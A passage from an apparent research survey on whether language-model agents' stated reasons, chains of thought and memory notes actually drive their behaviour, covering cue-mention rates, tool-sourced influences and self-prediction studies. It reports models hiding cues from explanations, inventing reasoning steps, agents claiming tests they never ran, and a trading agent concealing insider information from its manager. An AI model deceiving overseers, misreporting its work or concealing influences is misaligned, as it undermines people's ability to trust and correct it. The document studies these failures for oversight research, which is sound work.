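so a 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.41. The two batches of the original differ by only three runs, and the paraphrase falls between them, so neither chance nor the exact wording explains the effect. Filler gives nearly the same result as deletion, which rules out the length of the prompt. The swapped goal sends Ilse to the market in 58 runs instead of about nine. Ilse therefore responds to what the entry means.

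Without the entry, Ilse still goes to the footbridge in 41 runs, perhaps because Ilse is a carpenter and the bridge is visibly broken. The explanation "I went because it was my goal for the day" would therefore give only one of the causes.

If Ilse had still gone to the footbridge in 70 runs after the deletion, the diary entry would have had no detectable effect, perhaps because Ilse ignored it or because its role as carpenter was enough on its own. To tell which, the experimenters would also have to remove the role and compare runs with and without the entry. If the paraphrase had produced only 45 visits, they could no longer attribute the effect of the deletion to losing the goal. If the swapped goal had reduced visits to the footbridge without increasing visits to the market, the new text would have disrupted Ilse's behavior without guiding it.

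### Edits to a chain of thought

This kind of test became established in research on chains of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning, the model had not needed the remaining sentences to reach it.

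In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer for the share owning at least four is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

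The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time for algebra problems but less than 10% for three sets of school science questions. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning gave nearly the same ranking of tasks by how much the reasoning mattered. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and putting rows of dots in its place did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from the particular phrasing or from extra computation alone.

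On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. Agents may likewise rely less on a written plan when they would have taken the same action anyway. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning. Their tests can show that the written reasoning had little influence on the answer, but reasoning that does influence the answer may still leave out other causes.

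The reasoning in that study was mostly three to six sentences long. Newer reasoning models are trained to write much longer chains of reasoning, and they are harder to mislead. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine such models at five points. The alterations included wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. In most cases the models still reached the right answer almost every time, though they sometimes wrote more than three times as much to do so.

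The reasoning may still have affected the answers, because after a false step a model often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" and corrected itself within the reasoning. The researchers had also selected problems that all nine models could solve. Paraphrasing, which was supposed to be harmless, lowered accuracy because it removed many of these expressions of doubt. An experimenter who paraphrases a diary should therefore check that the new version expresses as much doubt as the original.

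*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise found that altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributed this to redundancy. An agent that states its goal in a plan, an intention and a memory note has the same redundancy, so finding no effect from editing one of them is little evidence about the other two.

It is often unclear how an edit to free text should change the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which every edit implied exactly one new answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and then giving a score. If the researchers change an item from true to false, the score should change by that item's weight. They recorded how often a model's answer followed from its own checklist, and how often it also followed from the edited one.

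On three of the four tasks, the average for the 12 models was 18 to 23 percentage points lower once they also had to follow the edit. The largest Qwen 3 model went from 83% to 70% in marking chemistry answers. When it had to trace a short computer program step by step and predict the output, it went from 74% to 16%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output directly and ignore the altered trace. That is sensible if the aim is a correct prediction, but it means that the trace did not control the answer. When Somov and colleagues gave models a tool to calculate the result from the text, the problem largely disappeared. (They had switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so these results are not about reasoning models.)

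### A stated reason for rejecting an option

An experimenter can also leave the statement alone and change the fact it cites. If a model says it rejected an option because some fact was missing, adding that fact should make the option more attractive. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with questions about films and people, where the options were possible answers, each with a short profile.

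One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked the question again under five conditions:

- with nothing changed;
- with a sentence about the director's death added to the rejected film's profile;
- with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added there instead;
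- with the sentence about the death added to the profile of a third film that the model had not mentioned;
- with the irrelevant sentence added to that third film's profile.

Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall*, which was not one of the two films in the question, only when Rastogi added the sentence about the death to that film's profile. The sentence was false, because Rastogi had taken it from another film's profile and changed the name, but the model's only stated objection had been that the information was missing.

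Rastogi repeated this with 1,264 questions in three groups. The first group used three models and four options per question, the second used three other models and four options, and the third used the original models and six options. The models always picked their most probable next word, and without edits they repeated their original choice every time. In the table, "25 to 7" means that in 25 questions the model chose the edited option with the first edit named in that row but not with the second, and in seven questions it chose that option only with the second. The p-values are corrected for 12 comparisons.

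| Comparison | First models, 4 options | Other models, 4 options | First models, 6 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, rejected option | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.00) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, rejected vs unmentioned option | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 to 18 (p = 1.00) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
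| Irrelevant sentence, rejected vs unmentioned option | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.00) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

In the first group, the two edits led to different outcomes in only 32 of about 380 questions. Supplying the missing fact worked better in 25 of these and the irrelevant sentence in 7, a ratio of 3.57. This result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the net advantage of the missing fact was under five percentage points, and most stated reasons made no visible difference to the choice.

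The strongest result came from a control that added an irrelevant sentence, unrelated to the stated reason, to one of six options. The model switched to that option more often when it was the one the model had rejected than when it was one the model had not mentioned. The rejected option is probably the model's second choice, so a small change may be enough to make the model switch to it, though Rastogi's check of a related explanation was inconclusive. Without this control, an experimenter could easily have counted some of these switches as evidence for the stated reason.

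The sentences with the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, which further weakens the result. Among the third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.099, without correction). Scoring was difficult, as in Wang's poker study. An early version of the program that read the answers recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check. If this error had not been fixed, there would have been six significant results instead of four.

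Rastogi also found that about 32% of specific rejections were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The models might not have produced many of their reasons without being asked. In a pilot, they named a rejected option and its defect in 72.5% of questions when asked to and in 20.8% when not.

The model answered each new question without its earlier rejection in the context, so the experiment tests whether the missing fact matters in a second decision. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the first decision.

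### Memories, lessons and plans

Some agents store records of earlier attempts to do better next time. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguishes raw experience, the full records of successful attempts, from condensed experience, the lessons an agent draws from its attempts. Condensed experience is more like the reflections in a diary. The researchers emptied, corrupted or replaced both kinds in four systems.

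On most tasks, altering the raw experience lowered success rates considerably, while altering the lessons hardly lowered them at all. One system, ReasoningBank, gives agents only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but their content mattered very little, since replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly.

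The effect also depends on the task. On one set of 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent running on Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its experience intact and 63 to 65 with altered lessons. Altering the raw experience also gave 63 to 65 correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's existing knowledge was enough to answer the questions without either.

These experiments mostly measured success, so they could have missed lessons that changed what an agent did without changing whether it succeeded. Zhao and colleagues also examined tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B on shopping websites, they attributed 79% of these failures to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal. Some of these failures may have been due to chance, but if the attribution is right, the agents did act on their lessons, and this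 hurt their performance.

Zhao and colleagues think one problem is that many lessons are too vague to guide an action. Reflections in long simulations are often even vaguer. "I must be more patient" gives an agent little to act on compared with "the baker opens at nine," which could change where it goes.

The measured influence of a plan may also depend on how far the task has progressed. Mehta and Datta had Llama 3.1 70B write a plan for tasks in a simulated household. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the plan and compared the model's internal states before each action. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the states differed by 0.453 before the first action and by 0.110 before the second.

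Deleting a plan after several steps may be too late to remove its effects. The model's first action and the thought behind it were in both histories, and could have preserved part of the plan. In a small test with Qwen3, the difference in internal states grew over time instead of shrinking. Mehta and Datta did not measure choices of action, so even a large difference might not have changed what the agent did.

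In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) come closer to editing the notes of a long-running agent. They left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, without a task. The program cleared the agents' context every hour but kept their memory files. Twelve agents recorded a technique for jumping while moving. The thirteenth did not, and it never got onto a raised platform. This fits the idea that the notes guided the agents, but an agent that never climbed would also have had nothing to record.

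The researchers therefore edited the memory files after the 30 hours and gave the agents measurable tasks, such as building a tall tower. Agents did worse on a task after losing the entries about a technique it needed, and removing a false belief improved their performance. These results show that agents can depend on what they have written, at least when it is specific and useful for the task.

However, the entries were about the island, not the agents. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the designers' description of them as curious and easily bored. But these agents also had a reduced system prompt, so the comparison cannot isolate the description's effect. The agents had not written the description themselves, either. *COGENT* (2026) reports that a simulated computer user with low "carefulness" submitted an appointment request without reviewing it, but it shows only one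 run per setting, which is too few to separate the trait's effect from chance.

No published experiment appears to have edited an agent's diary, daily goal or self-written identity partway through a long social simulation and counted what the agent did next. Ng and colleagues say that a changed identity profile does not show that an agent's actions changed. Their simulation would suit such a test because it produces the same events whenever the actions and the random seed are the same. Experimenters could repeatedly replay a run up to the moment when the agent Seraveth vowed not to "rationalize inaction as strategy", restore its memory, delete the vow in half the runs, and compare how often it waits with and without the vow.

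### What an effect proves

If Seraveth waited more often without the vow, the vow would have affected what Seraveth did after writing it. As with the false diary entry about the crisps, this would not show that the vow was accurate about what came before it.

Something similar happened in Shkolnikov's number game, where the models had no secret number until they answered. Once an answer was in the conversation, their preferences followed that number in about 99% of continuations. Their explanations also fitted the number, though they had made no earlier choice to explain. But when Shkolnikov supplied both a number and a reason in advance, the models gave the supplied reason.

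A goal can also organise a model's behaviour even if it came from somebody else. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov uses the term "emergence misattribution" for seeing a deceptive strategy in a new situation and concluding that the model developed it independently. The strategy may have come from the prompt or training.

Shkolnikov tested this in a simulated trading firm with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip, and a manager asked whether it had received non-public information. Some prompts gave only Alpha's role. Others added the objective of keeping the gains and a warning that an honest report would forfeit them. A third set also supplied the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic to the objective and warning increased the preference for concealment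 by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Much of what might look like Alpha's own scheming therefore depended on a tactic that Shkolnikov had written.

An objective in the prompt can also affect behaviour without making the model pursue it. Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximise returns and varied whether concealment would keep the gains or lose them. A model pursuing returns should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. With positively worded questions, however, the instruction increased the preference for concealment in both cases. For Gemma, the increase was 12 points when concealment kept the gains and 3 points when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs.

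The attack on Hugging Face raises the same question outside a laboratory game. Shkolnikov points out that the test's prompt gave the agents their objective, while the surrounding program kept calling the models, returned the results and preserved their state. The agents' persistence showed their capabilities, but not that they had a malicious objective of their own.

Shkolnikov reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and knows of no experiment that establishes such an objective from deceptive behaviour. The standard may be impossible to meet, since everything a model does depends on its training and its input. Experimenters could run a narrower test by restarting the invented town from the evening before Ilse wrote its goal, removing the line that makes Ilse a carpenter, and counting how often the next morning's diary still mentions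 the footbridge. If the goal usually disappears, the designers' instruction helped produce it. The diary's explanation that the goal helped send Ilse to the bridge would still be correct.

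## Planting a hidden influence to see whether the agent reports it

Removing the line that makes Ilse a carpenter would show whether the line helped produce Ilse's goal, but not whether Ilse could have named it as a cause. To check an explanation, an experimenter has to know at least one cause of the behaviour in advance. The simplest way is to add a cue to the model's input and confirm that it changes the answer. The experimenter then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

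### Counting mentions

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter asks again, this time adding that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the experimenter treats the professor's opinion as an influence and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Doing this with many questions gives a mention rate:

mention rate = (switches to the cued answer with an explanation that mentions the cue) / (all switches to the cued answer)

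If 60 of 200 answers switch to the cued option, and the explanations for 24 of those 60 mention the professor, the mention rate is 24/60, or 40%. The other 140 answers don't count because the model did not follow the cue, so it had no such influence to report.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed answers to an authority or arranged worked examples so that their answers formed a pattern. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues.

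In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. By Young's account, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. When further reinforcement learning made a model use such cues more, its explanations mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

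Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a cue and then with each of six cues. Five of the cues were text, and they led to 10,276 switches to the cued answer. Young scored the explanations in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, Young searched for telltale phrases and had a panel of three other models decide the cases where the search found nothing.

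| Cue | Mention rate, Claude as judge | Mention rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
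| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest mention rate under one method and the highest under the other. If a model writes that a professor favours C, then works through the problem and arrives at C, the phrase search counts this as a mention, but a judge may decide that the reasoning did not depend on the professor. Either criterion is defensible, but a mention rate means little unless we know which the researchers used.

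Rates also differed greatly between models. As judged by Claude, they ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the model itself may have changed.

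In a rough keyword count, the reasoning text also mentioned the cue about 87.5% of the time, and the final answer only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks this shows that models suppress the admission. But they may just have kept their final answers short, since the prompt asked them to select one option. Either way, someone who reads only an agent's messages to others could miss influences that its reasoning text mentions.

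### Cues that arrive through tools

A cue in an exam question is part of what the user wrote, but an agent gets much of its information from tools, such as a search of its emails or memory. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of a cue affects whether the agent reports it.

In one of their scenarios, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative, either through a plain summary of the user's views or through raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning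 stated the decision to adapt to it, and counted how often it did. This is a stricter test than looking for any mention of the cue.

All 15 models stated this decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model. All 15 also stated it more often for summaries than for raw material.

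These rates do not take into account how often the models followed the cue at all, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often they followed it without saying so:

unreported following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers with a stated decision)

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision to follow it, the rate of unreported following is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30% of all answers. In every model, unreported following was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results.

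Some of this difference may come from coincidence rather than worse reporting. Each scenario has only two preferred sides, so an answer can match the cue by chance, with no influence to report. If tool results influenced the models less, more of the matching answers would be coincidences, and fewer explanations would state a decision to adapt. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they could not eliminate it.

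Instructions had mixed effects. When the prompt told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in unreported cue-following between user messages and tool results shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without reporting them. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning made little difference.

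Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to spot answers that had followed a cue. When an answer that had followed the cue was randomly paired with one that hadn't, the first had the higher score 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised this rate by one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

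### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, so models might not make the same omissions when answering ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a bias that models already had. They asked 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with each question in a separate conversation. A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself.

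For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. One of its explanations was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no in 126 of 200 responses, this time explaining that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but the model can't have been applying one rule to both questions.

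Random mistakes would also produce some contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for counting a pair as unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour yes or no across all questions of the same type, and it had to do worse on the question where the favoured answer was wrong. GPT-4o mini met these conditions in 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking in 0.04% (two pairs).

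The low rates are hard to interpret. An earlier version of the study found rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, but they fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is higher than several models' rates. Different wording may also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its explanation could be honest. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument without changing its facts.

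The researchers also found made-up work in correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. No such examination appears in its reasoning. In a separate conversation, the same model classified this step as invalid. AI Village's agents made similar claims about tests they had never run, but Claude's false claim was in its reasoning.

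### A tool that only sounds helpful

An experimenter can also keep the situation the same and check whether the model's report changes. Szeider did this with the impossible data task, in which a tool described as resetting the models' processing lowered their ratings of distress without helping them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell from 5 to 3 after it used the tool, and its description of itself changed from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic".

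Follow-up runs tested which part of the wording mattered. Szeider kept the tool's description, which invited models to use it when they noticed strain, but replaced the soothing message that the tool returned. Ratings still fell by 1.29 points, about as much as with the full version. With a plainer description and the original message, the effect was smaller in Grok 4 and absent in GPT-5.1. The replacements weren't entirely neutral, because the new message still described the processing state as reset and the new description offered a fresh start.

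The models might have been following the tool's implied instruction to feel better, so Szeider told them to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words like "strain" as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings significantly after using the tool. Opus 4.5 stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The ratings may also have fallen because of when the models chose to use the tool. If they used it when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The neutral status check controls for this only partly, because its description did not invite use under strain. Comparing whole runs avoids the problem, since Szeider decided which tool each run had. Opus's ratings rose by 0.65 points from early to late in runs with the reset tool and by 1.60 in runs with the status check. But all four models used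 the reset tool more often than the status check, so they may have had fewer rejected submissions by the same point in the run.

Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can give a patient real relief because the patient expects it to. The models' ratings might likewise reflect a real change inside them, though not progress on the task.

### Defending an answer the model did not give

The experiment in which people defended a face they had not chosen has a counterpart for language models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better chatbot response in each of 200 pairs and explain their choices. After a model chose B, the experimenter replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. In a control condition, the experimenter used the same wording but named the response the model had chosen.

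Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In an example from a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 criticised response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused, clear and relevant after the experimenter claimed that the model had preferred A. People did much worse when Wu gave them a similar task, noticing only 9% of 200 swaps. But they could not see a record of their choice, whereas the models' original answers were still in the context.

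To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu ran the test again with only the chosen letter in the context. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, and three other models also accepted it significantly more often. Six models still caught nearly every error. Wu concludes that detection often depends on matching text rather than on genuine self-monitoring. The six models' success is consistent with this conclusion, because they could still read the chosen letter.

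A model may accept a false attribution because it is going along with the user, not because it has lost track of its choice. When the experimenter named the right choice but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, most models gave in, at a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models for which Wu ran this condition correctly. Wu treats giving in to pressure as a separate failure because many of these models had corrected the false attribution when it was stated calmly. If a model accepted the false attribution and also gave in to pressure, it is hard to tell whether it had lost track of its choice or was going along with the user.

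In Shkolnikov's number game, when the experimenter had put a secret value in the models' context beforehand, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. An agent that keeps accurate notes on its choices may therefore describe them very well later.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to their own earlier answer when they can see it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, with models changing their minds in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An agent may therefore be especially reluctant to abandon a decision that its diary presents as its own.

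### Omission and invention

An explanation that leaves out a cue may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hidden-cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's internal computation is spread over many parts, and any short text has to omit most of it. METR also argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is incomplete.

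This objection is strongest when a cue gives away the answer. A model that reads "the answer is C" needs no reasoning to answer C, so it may have nothing to write down. If it invents a calculation that leads to C, the explanation is misleading in a way that silence would not have been. A mention rate counts both leaving out the cue and inventing a calculation as failures. The difference matters a lot for an agent's diary, which may still be useful if it omits a cause but not if it invents one.

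Zaman and Srivastava tested how much of the cue's influence passed through the reasoning. Let C be the cued answer, "old reasoning" the text the model wrote without the cue, and "new reasoning" the text it wrote with the cue but without mentioning it:

direct effect = P(C | cue, old reasoning) − P(C | no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(C | no cue, new reasoning) − P(C | no cue, old reasoning)

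Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives C a probability of 10% with the old reasoning and no cue. Adding only the cue raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Substituting only the new reasoning raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this case, much of the professor's influence comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the professor.

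The researchers found such indirect effects for a professor's opinion in all three small models and on all three sets of questions they tested. When data tags revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that this cue needs little reasoning. The indirect effects show that the reasoning text influenced the answer, but a reader of that text still wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion was the reason for the answer.

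Their other argument is weaker. They had the models answer each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance rose close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations. They interpret this as evidence that single explanations are merely incomplete. But the chance rises with k for any cue that a model mentions occasionally. If two of ten explanations mention the cue, one picked at random has a 20% chance of mentioning it, and five picked at random have a 78% chance of including at least one that does, even though the individual explanations are no more faithful.

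Counting mentions is also difficult. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite these errors because most explanations contain no mention. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only explanations without any of the cue's words, and their conclusions did not change.

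In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to existing tests more generally. A model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, and can change its answer because of a missing comma, so one run with the cue and one without can't establish that the cue changed the answer. Asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. They also note that a model may answer from what it already knows and ignore the part of the input the experimenter altered.

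These are good reasons to distrust single-run tests, including Young's, which asked each question only once without a cue. But testing is still worthwhile, because repeated runs and filler text can deal with much of the problem, as they do for an edited diary entry. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times, then up to 100 times for the models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified as unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions, but they accept that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe.

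Lanham and colleagues point out that a post-hoc explanation, written after the model has settled on its answer, can still be faithful. For example, an agent may choose to go to the market because its food is running out, and only afterwards write that it needed food. The explanation is true even though it came too late to have caused the decision.

### Unreported influences in long simulations

The hidden-cue studies mostly concern single answers, and even Gema and colleagues supplied the one tool call instead of letting the model choose it. We therefore can't infer from these studies how often an agent in a simulated town would leave out a cause of its actions. But such a town contains many influences that work like planted cues, and the experimenter controls most of them.

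A persona is the easiest hidden influence to vary. An experimenter could give an agent a grudge in half the runs, check whether it turns down more proposals in those runs, and count how often it cites the grudge as a reason. In Emergence World, however, the designers told agents not to mention their personality, so a low mention rate would partly measure obedience. The experimenter would first have to remove that instruction.

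The effect of scarcity is harder for an agent to report correctly. Suppose agents in MicroVerse attack each other more often when water costs more. An agent can see that it has little water, but it never sees the runs in which water cost less and it left its neighbour alone. It may sincerely explain its attack by the neighbour's hostility. The neighbour may really have been hostile, and that may have contributed to the attack, but comparing the runs would show that the cost of water mattered too.

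Other agents' behaviour reaches an agent mainly through observations, messages and memory, which resemble Gema and colleagues' tool results more than a user's direct statement. Its influence is also often implicit, as Kade's neighbours in the mixed town did not need to recommend theft for Kade to learn from them that people steal. If models are less likely to report influences they have to infer from raw material, Kade's own account would be a poor way to detect the neighbours' influence.

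Agents may just as easily overlook the influence of their own past. In Young's experiment, the cue claiming that the model had given the same answer before was mentioned least often, according to Claude's judgements. An old diary entry similarly tells the agent about its past each time the program loads it. An experimenter could plant an entry saying that the agent had decided to spend its mornings at the market, rerun the same day many times with and without the entry, and ask the agent each evening why it went where it did.

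The mention rate would need an adjustment, because agents in a town sometimes do the suggested thing without the planted entry. If an agent goes to the market in 20 of 100 runs without the entry and in 50 of 100 with it, the entry accounts for about 30 of the 50 visits, but nobody can tell which 30. If 12 of the 50 explanations mention the entry, the unadjusted mention rate is 24%. All 12 mentions could come from the roughly 30 visits that the entry caused, so the agent reported the entry's influence in at most about 40% of those visits.

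## Testing whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

An agent that says it went to the market because of a planted diary entry may only be making a good guess. The entry is in its context and mentions the market, so anyone who read it and the action log would probably give the same explanation. Guesses like this fail when the cause is something like a habit from training, which is when an agent's own account would be most useful.

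An experimenter can test whether an agent is doing more than guessing about itself by giving an observer the same evidence and comparing how often each is right. If the agent is right more often, this suggests it has privileged access. The observer has to be a different model, because a second copy of the agent with the same text in its context would have access to everything the first one has.

### Predicting one's own answers

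In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with questions about how a model would respond to a hypothetical prompt. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and it was asked for the second character of its continuation, the right answer would be "u". The model had to reply immediately, without writing out the continuation first.

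They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of this kind about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same number about Llama's. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

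The models also learned to predict how often their answers would have a given property, even though the training examples gave only the most likely answer. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict "a" as its second character 70% of the time. Llama's average error in predicting such frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own answers. The other model, trained on Llama's answers, still had an average error of 21.3.

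In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any further questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. We would expect them to match the old behaviour more often if it had only memorised facts about itself.

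This is good evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, but that access is very limited. Before the special training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Even after the training, they could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own response correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama's response correctly 76.5% of the time. Claudius's discounts probably came from a similar readiness to give in, and this result suggests that an outsider could predict such a tendency as well as the model can.

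Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself. To predict the second character of its answer, it would work out the answer internally and then pick out that character. This would explain why it fails when the answer is long, because a model can't compute a whole story before writing its first word. It would also mean that the model knows what it would say but not why. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Laine and colleagues came closer to testing whether models know their reasons. Models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow in a given situation, and all of them did only marginally better than chance.

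An agent's day in a simulated town is much more like a story than a single word. The day also depends on what the other agents do, which the agent can't simulate by consulting itself. A model may therefore predict its next word well but still get its next action wrong, as Szeider's Gemini agent did.

### Comparing near-twins

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are so different, rather than because Llama has special access to its own workings. A more similar model might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore tested 21 open models, including near-twins such as versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

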